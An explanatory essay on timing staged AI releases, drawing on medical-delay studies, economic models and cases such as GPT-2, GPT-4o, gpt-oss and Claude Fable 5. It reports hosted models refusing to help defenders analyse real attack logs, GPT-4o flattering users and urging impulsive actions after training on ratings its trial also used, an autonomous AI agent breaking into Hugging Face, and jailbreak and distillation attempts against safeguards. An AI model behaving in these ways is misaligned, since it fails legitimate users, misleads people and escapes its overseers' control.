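Six months is the best of these lengths whether each month of delay loses 3 units or 0.9, but the loss from choosing a worse length differs a lot. A two-year trial is worse than publishing at once if delay loses 3 units a month, but still much better if it loses 0.9.

In this example, each percentage-point increase in the share of harmful models caught is worth 0.72 units. Another month of the trial is therefore worthwhile only if it raises that share by more than about four points using the higher figure for the loss from delay, or just over one point using the lower figure.

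### What does waiting cost a cancer patient?

In *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, Hanna, King and colleagues (2020) combined 34 studies covering seven types of cancer and nearly 1.3 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6–8% higher risk of death. The increase was 8% for breast surgery (confidence interval 3% to 13%) and 6% for lung surgery, though the lung interval was wide enough to include no effect.

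These risks compound, so a 12-week delay in breast surgery would raise the risk of death by about 26%. If 12% of patients would die without a delay, as Hanna and colleagues assume, waiting 12 weeks would add roughly 30 deaths per 1,000 women.

These figures describe patients who were mostly waiting without treatment. When Hanna and colleagues estimated the effect of delay between diagnosis and surgery, they left out studies in which most patients had neoadjuvant therapy. A woman who has chemotherapy first may also wait three months or more for her operation, but doctors are treating her cancer while she waits.

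The difference seems to matter a lot. In the ten pooled breast cancer trials, 412 of every 1,000 women in the surgery-first group died within 15 years. A 26% higher death rate would have raised that to nearly 490. In the chemotherapy-first group, 409 of every 1,000 died.

This is only a rough comparison, because changing the order delays surgery but brings chemotherapy forward. Hanna and colleagues also found a 9% higher risk of death for each four-week delay in chemotherapy after breast surgery. Women who had chemotherapy first avoided that delay, which may have offset the harm of a later operation.

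Another result suggests that the problem is time without treatment. In a single hospital study, each additional four weeks between the end of neoadjuvant chemotherapy and breast surgery was associated with a 28% higher risk of death. But the confidence interval ran from 5% to 56%, and the estimate changed when Hanna and colleagues included studies with weaker data.

Keeping a finished AI model private for six months is like leaving a patient untreated before surgery. Offering hosted access during those months is closer to giving chemotherapy first, because many users get much of the model's benefit before the weights are released. But people who need the weights themselves may get almost nothing from hosted access.

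### How reliable are the delay estimates?

All 34 studies looked back at patients' records, and none assigned patients to wait. Patients with heart trouble or other illnesses often wait longer while doctors investigate, and they are also more likely to die. Hanna and colleagues included only studies that accounted for other illnesses or general fitness, but records rarely include everything that worries a surgeon, and what they leave out would make delay look more harmful than it is.

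Other biases work in the opposite direction, making waiting look safer than it is. Doctors may rush the sickest patients into surgery, while patients who survive a long wait may have slower-growing tumours. *Impact of Time to Surgery on Outcome in Wilms Tumor* cites an American study of 514,000 people with colon cancer, in which patients who had surgery within a week of diagnosis died at a 56% higher rate than those who had it after 7 to 30 days. Fast surgery is unlikely to have caused all those extra deaths, because many of these patients probably needed emergency surgery, for example for a blocked bowel.

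Estimates of the size of the effect also vary. In six studies of breast surgery, the increase in deaths ranged from 1% to 14% per four weeks of delay. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, a newer meta-analysis, reports a 39% increase for a 12-week treatment delay, compared with 26% for surgery in the earlier review. Chance explains very little of the variation among the studies in the newer meta-analysis.

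Hanna and colleagues warn against using their figures for individual patients or for delays beyond 16 weeks. Delay probably does harm, but researchers know only roughly how much, even with records from more than a million people. An AI developer has no comparable data, so it should check whether its decision would change if the harm from delay were several times larger or smaller than its best guess.

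### Why does it matter that release is irreversible?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible choices call for extra caution. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. It can't restore the valley after building the dam, but if it waits a year, it can still build, and by then it may know more about what the dam and the valley are worth.

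A government that only compares the average costs and benefits of building today will build too readily, because it ignores what it could learn by waiting. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since someone who cares only about the average result should still be willing to give something up for the chance to avoid a mistake.

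The 44.8 units in the invented example are an option value of this kind, and they exist because nobody can recall published weights. Suppose the developer could recall them after only a tenth of the damage had occurred. A harmful release would then do 90 units of damage instead of 900, and publishing now would be worth 84.8 units. Even a model that failed the trial would be worth publishing on average, so the trial would add nothing, and the developer should publish now and monitor for harm.

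The argument for waiting rests on two questionable assumptions, that useful information will arrive during the wait and that waiting leaves the choice open. Some patients never reach surgery because their cancer grows during the delay, so for them the delay is irreversible too. When both acting and waiting can close off options, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either, and the developer has to compare the sizes of the two losses.

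### Does learning take time or use?

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached different conclusions, largely because they disagree about how people learn that a technology is harmful.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that learning takes time. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a "disaster", after which some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and the likelihood falls at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

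The best policy in this model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand as confidence grows. In one example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

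The 40-year figure is so high in large part because these assumptions make learning slow. Under them, 20 years without a disaster lowers the chance of one from 20% to about 8%, and another 20 years lowers it to about 3%. If dangerous flaws usually showed up within two years, confidence would grow ten times faster. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer should keep one model on hosted access.

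In this model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also keep growing, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. But this result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. For smaller damages, faster improvement favours faster adoption. The published version includes the condition that damages be large, which was missing from the abstract of the 2023 working paper.

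Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private companies will adopt too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage. In the invented example, a developer that would bear a third of the 900-unit loss would value the trial at 8.8 units instead of 44.8. At the same delay cost, it would accept a wait of about three months, while society would benefit from waiting up to 15 months.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harm by using the technology. In the two-period model, the chance of discovering in the first period that a harmful technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, ranging from zero if nobody does to certainty if everyone does.

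When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from using a technology can justify adopting it even if it looks too risky at first. Suppose a technology brings 100 units of benefit per period if it is harmless and a net loss of 900 if it is harmful. If using it taught us nothing about whether it is harmful, it would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below 10%.

Now suppose the chance is 15%, and a planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 50 units on average. But the planner then knows whether to continue, and the second period is worth 76.5 units on average. The whole experiment gains 26.5. With these numbers, trying the technology is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 17%. (The January 2024 draft prints the general formula for this limit with a minus sign where its own payoff calculation gives a plus. The 17%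 comes from the payoff calculation.)

The table shows how being able to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even if nobody could learn, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
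| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

This supports developers offering hosted access fairly early and taking more care over publication. But Gans assumes that one bad period can do only limited damage. If a hosted model could help someone cause a disaster within days, switching it off afterwards would do little good, and the case for learning through use would be much weaker.

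Gans also assumes that using a technology reveals the harm that matters, which is doubtful if the main danger comes from people who fine-tune the published weights. When adoption is irreversible, his planner can limit the risk by adopting the technology in only part of the economy. A developer can't publish part of a model in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to publish a smaller or older model and watch what people do with it, but that may not reveal much about a more capable one.

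Developers probably need to learn from both internal tests and public use. Their staff can test fine-tuning themselves, but they may not anticipate the frauds that strangers will invent. Gans makes a similar point about social media algorithms, whose effects on behaviour may appear only after wide use.

### Surgery for a condition that is already fatal

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without an operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may make the operation safer, but the patient could die first. (A patient also consents to the risk, which most people affected by an AI launch have not done.)

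In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would cure ageing and raise that to 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%.

This result depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom acknowledges that if very long delays made human extinction less likely, they could be justified for the sake of future generations.

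A second model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time, in years, is:

(1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that a launch today would fail, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (about 0.07%), and ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best.

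The formula compares lives lost by waiting with lives saved by making the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year's research lowers the risk by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die in that year and miss the benefits. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's research lowers it by five points, and the best wait is more than nine years.

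Bostrom expects research to speed up once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the following five. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

Many of the best pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* last either 3.6 months, when the first phase ends, or 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fastest phases. This is because waiting makes sense only while progress is fast. The model gives a good reason to pause after building a system rather than before, but the pause lengths it recommends mostly reflect the assumed length of each phase.

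Bostrom also considers a case where people get some of the benefit before the launch. If better medicine cuts the death rate to its post-launch level as soon as the pause begins, the best pause in the same scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. As with chemotherapy before surgery, people can wait longer if they are being treated in the meantime.

### What repeated tests add

Unlike in the models above, the decision-maker in Bostrom's last model doesn't know the risk. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The decision-maker runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would therefore pass four times out of five.

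Even such weak tests are informative when the decision-maker knows so little. At the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The risk is still far too uncertain to settle the matter after either result, but the result can change how long to wait.

In eight scenarios, Bostrom compared the best policy that used tests with the best fixed pause without them. Tests improved the expected result in all eight, by 0.06% to 3.6%, but did not always lead to more caution. In one scenario, they lengthened the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowered the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rose from 15.4% to 16.9%. Good test results had shown that some systems were probably safe enough to launch early, and the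 years gained outweighed the extra risk.

A developer that agrees to a hosted trial should therefore be willing to end it early after strong evidence of safety and to extend it after bad results. If it fixes the length in advance and ignores the results until the end, it loses part of the trial's potential benefit.

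## Which AI releases can be undone, and what have staged releases revealed?

A developer can sometimes withdraw a hosted model within a day, but many effects of the release remain, including copied outputs and customers' reliance on the model.

Developers have been releasing models in steps since at least 2019. They have usually learned something from the earlier step, but it is hard to find a case where the findings clearly determined the next one. The clearest reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT. The update had looked good in a small trial, but a problem emerged within days of general release.

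### What can a developer take back?

| Step | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model, from all staff | Code the model wrote, staff's knowledge and any effects outside the company |
| Selected outside users | Their access | Outputs they copied and whatever they learned |
| General hosted access | The model, for everyone at once | Copied outputs on a much larger scale, harm already done and users' dependence |
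| Open weights | Nothing that people have downloaded | The model itself and every altered version |

Whether a release can be undone depends more on where the weights are held than on how many people use the model. A developer might send weights to only ten approved researchers, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points out that it can't fully monitor whether they pass them on. In 2019, OpenAI gave some research partners its GPT-2 language model under a legal agreement and let partners use the larger versions through a secure interface, as described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI could switch off the interface at any time, but it would have had to rely on partners to delete every copy of a model it had handed over.

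Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through hosted access, by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. This practice is called distillation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this. Even if Anthropic withdrew the original model, a competitor's model would keep the abilities it had gained.

Even announcing a model is partly irreversible, because other developers learn what is possible. By late 2019, Solaiman and colleagues no longer thought secrecy could work for GPT-2. OpenAI had already described the model and published smaller versions, so a determined group could build the largest one itself.

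A hosted trial becomes harder to reverse the longer it runs, because users gradually come to depend on the model. A company that has tried a model for a week can go back to its old software, but after a year it may have rebuilt its products around the model. The developer can reduce this problem by telling users at the start that it may withdraw the model.

European law makes reversibility a condition of some trials. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company also needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved, who can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted. The test can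 last up to six months, with a possible extension of another six.

That last condition covers the system's effects as well as the system itself. If a ranking system wrongly rejects a good applicant, a recruiter can overrule it while the job is still open, but switching the system off after someone else has been hired doesn't help the applicant. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public usually can't meet this condition, because it doesn't know what people do with the answers.

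Article 60 doesn't specify when a developer may publish weights, but a developer planning a hosted trial could ask the same question about each use it allows: who could undo a bad output, and how quickly?

### How can an outsider tell whether a trial mattered?

A trial informed a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. Outsiders can seldom see this directly. A developer that releases a system after a good result might have released it anyway. The evidence that a trial informed the decision is stronger if the developer changed its plans after a finding or published a threshold beforehand.

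| Case | What came first | Time taken | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of smaller versions | Nine months from smallest to largest | Probably small |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Hosted access | 12 days until the weights leaked | None, because the leak pre-empted the decision |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A test with a small number of users | About five days from the start of general release to full withdrawal | The test supported a bad release, and wider use reversed it |
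| gpt-oss, 2025 | Tests of worst-case misuse | About three weeks' delay to the planned launch | The tests supported publication |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Access to a similar model for selected organisations | Nine weeks | Partial, because the release depended mostly on new safeguards |

### GPT-2 and the nine-month schedule

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text in coherent paragraphs, which was impressive in 2019. OpenAI built four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In February it published only the smallest because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone in an email or automate abuse on social media.

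The other versions followed in May, August and November. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced the staged plan only in the May update, so it had withheld the larger models before settling on a schedule.

OpenAI published weights at every stage, so it couldn't reverse any release and could only decline to make the next one. In effect, it was testing a small model to decide whether to release a larger one. That works only if people use the two in similar ways, which is doubtful when the larger model's better writing is the reason for concern.

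OpenAI and four research partners learned a good deal in those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. In its November announcement, OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the largest model. But most of the overall increase had come with the 774-million version, which was already public.

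An earlier Cornell result had been more worrying. In one group, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said such research made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to identify at least 99.9%.

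Raising a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% greatly reduces false accusations. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written. A detector that is 95% accurate on both machine and human writing would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all the machine-written articles and only about ten human ones.

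The main reassurance was that OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups, the actors most able to misuse a model.

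By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version five times larger. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Another group did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

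By November, other developers had published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway and said it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The final delay had some value as a demonstration but can't have prevented much harm, since anyone who wanted a larger model could already get one.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended this approach in an interview with MIT Technology Review, saying the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned whether it deserved so much fanfare. The practice did spread to his institute, which had staged the release of a similar model, Grover.

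OpenAI had said in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding by one of its partners, might change its plans. Perhaps a serious incident would have done so. OpenAI published all four versions despite several unfavourable findings, and it never said how bad a finding would have to be to stop a release.

Three years later, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, an order that a cautious developer might choose today. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. After that, a longer trial could not have kept them from becoming public, so a developer relying on a hosted trial also has to keep the weights secure.

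### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid new faults.

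OpenAI had diagnosed the problem in about two days and replaced the model for everyone in one more.

The trial before the release had failed badly, though. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old version. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the positive results from users.

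User approval was a poor surrogate endpoint here. People often enjoy flattery, so their ratings in a short trial may rise even as the advice gets worse. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and its trial included the same kind of ratings among its measures, so the model had in effect been trained for part of the test. OpenAI thinks the new signal contributed to the problem by weakening another signal that had limited sycophancy.

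A small trial can also miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If an update seriously harmed one user in a million, it would harm about 500 of them, but a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone it harmed.

OpenAI could restore the old model but could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice. Someone who left a job or stopped speaking to a relative that weekend might not have been able to reverse the decision on Tuesday. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

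Companies may take less care with changes they expect to be able to reverse. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI releases as a mix of cheap, frequent patches that a firm can reverse and rarer, more expensive changes that are harder to undo. OpenAI had treated the update as a patch. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards, it concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

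OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, block a launch over bad behaviour even if users' ratings looked good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. General use therefore informed both the withdrawal and the rules for later updates, whereas the earlier trial had led OpenAI towards the wrong decision.

### gpt-oss and the tests before publication

On July 11, 2025, days before the planned launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be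 deprecated." OpenAI published the weights on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

Hosted use can't show what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards, so OpenAI tried to find out. Its staff made the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company requires stronger protection against severe harm.

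The altered model stayed below "High" in both areas, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below "High". The altered model might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models do.

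The biology results were more mixed than that verdict suggests. Every model OpenAI compared scored above the average human baseline of 40% on questions about virology experiments. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, all of them beat 80% of PhD experts, though none reached the experts' consensus score. But they all fell short of the expert baselines on two tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network, even with hints.

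The outside assessor SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison. Before OpenAI had finished testing, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would add less to what was already available.

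That comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. On at least some of the tests, OpenAI's fine-tuned model could browse the web, while the Chinese models could not and had not been fine-tuned for the task. They might have done better with browsing and fine-tuning.

OpenAI invited outside experts to criticise its methods, and says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 of the recommendations and considered six of them highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and partly addressed the other (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

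METR's most important recommendation here, which OpenAI only partly addressed, was to have clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't disclose them. Since gpt-oss beat some human baselines and fell short of others, outsiders can't tell how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to stop the release.

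METR also had to show OpenAI its account before publishing. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. This is better evidence that testing mattered than a good result alone would be. OpenAI also postponed a launch to run more tests. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published its thresholds first.

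The tests also had to serve as a proxy for years of later use. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out groups with more resources, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes its own version. People can also apply techniques invented after August 2025.

### From selected defenders to general access in nine weeks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit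 them.

Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. That order makes sense because the company could find faults in the safeguards while using a less dangerous model.

By June 2, partners in the restricted release had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now the work people had to do afterwards, which was to check each report, write a repair and get users to install it. In response, Anthropic began shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them as it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

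Some of the benefit of early access didn't depend on learning anything about the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model early access as a head start for defenders. They note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Those repairs would have been useful even if Anthropic had already decided what to do next.

On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview but had new safeguards. Separate AI systems checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved cybersecurity organisations could use the same underlying model, named Claude Mythos 5,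 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

The speed of the release surprised some observers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released the model publicly less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards that general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it said its safeguards were robust enough.

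Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic chose to launch with imprecise safeguards. On June 2 it had described the difficulty of making safeguards both strong and precise. The ones it launched caught some harmless requests and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic said it had put safety and an early release ahead of precision, and would narrow the safeguards later. That trade-off is easier to make with a hosted model, because the developer can adjust the safeguards after launch.

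The evidence for the new safeguards came mainly from people trying to break them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic admitted that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop people using them at scale. It also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days to help it spot attacks.

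The Glasswing partners could not have supplied this evidence. Anthropic had chosen them because they defended important software, and they had no reason to attack its safeguards. Nine weeks of responsible use by 50 or even 200 such organisations is weak evidence of what criminals would try. The restricted period showed what the model could do and helped Anthropic plan wider access for defenders, but the decision to open a similar model to everyone depended mostly on separate tests.

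Anthropic has kept the restricted level alongside general access. In October 2026 it introduced three tiers for security professionals and placed the original Glasswing partners in the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic didn't publish weights in any of these steps, so it could still tighten or withdraw access at every level.

### The recall in June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the directive required it to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. To be sure of complying, the company suspended both models for all customers. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026) explains that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

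The models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. They had been unavailable for 19 days.

This shows that a company can recall a hosted model even after general release, and that a government can make it do so. No order could have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

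The recall was also much broader than the order, which restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's customers in the United States lost access too, as did the defenders who had upgraded to Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. A similar order a year after launch would have disrupted far more businesses.

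## What do rivals, attackers and defenders do during the delay?

While a developer withholds an AI model, another company may publish one that gives users roughly the same capability. Further delay then prevents much less harm, because publishing the first model would add little to what attackers already have. Postponing surgery doesn't carry this risk, because nobody else performs the operation in the meantime.

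Delaying a model's release protects people only while attackers lack a substitute for it, and only if defenders use the time. By recent estimates, the best models with published weights are about three months behind the best closed models overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Many defenders need about that long to put new protections in place.

### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides the people affected by withholding a model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the model's weights, train their own model on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a model released abroad. Defenders include the many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, and they often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and depend mostly on what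 anyone can download.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate while the developer restricts access. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, attackers find a substitute first about 58% of the time.

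Restriction gives attackers more access time than defenders if and only if the attackers' rate is higher. Access time is how long a group has the capability, with later years counting for less. Immediate release would give attackers and defenders the model on the same day, so any difference in their access time comes from the restriction.

Defenders can also have access to a model that won't help them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey doesn't claim that wider release would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's investigation traced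 it mainly to one of OpenAI's own internal research models.

### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

If sophisticated attackers will soon have a substitute, releasing the model expands their access less than it expands defenders' access. But release also gives the model to people who would otherwise have no substitute. The table applies Commey's baseline rates to the first year and assumes that opportunistic attackers would find no substitute.

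| Group | Has a substitute within a year under restriction | Increase if the developer releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100 percentage points |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, but opportunistic attackers gain the most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much damage they can do.

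The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds slightly more to attackers' capability than to defenders' (0.68 units against 0.61), even though the restriction had affected attackers less. Published weights also can't be recalled, which Commey counts as a separate loss.

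Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but opportunistic ones may not be able to, so even removable safeguards can prevent some harm.

At the baseline values, the head start narrowly beats publishing with safeguards. Its best length is 1.72 years, but the model allows no more than two years, and Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

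Which policy is best depends on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges of possible values, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with publishing with safeguards.

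### What is the chance that a head start works?

Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders now and will publish it in τ years. The head start works if the defenders have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. Early access alone isn't enough, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired.

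Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying their protection, and λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−μt) × e^(−λt). Multiplying this by μ gives the rate at which defenders finish first at that moment. Adding up those moments from the start to τ gives the chance of success:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished before the public release.

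If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and λ is 0.95, a six-month head start works about 52% of the time. The table also shows how the head start can fail.

| Length of head start | Defenders finish first | Attackers find a substitute first | Neither has finished at public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| 6 months | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 12 months | 64% | 31% | 5% |

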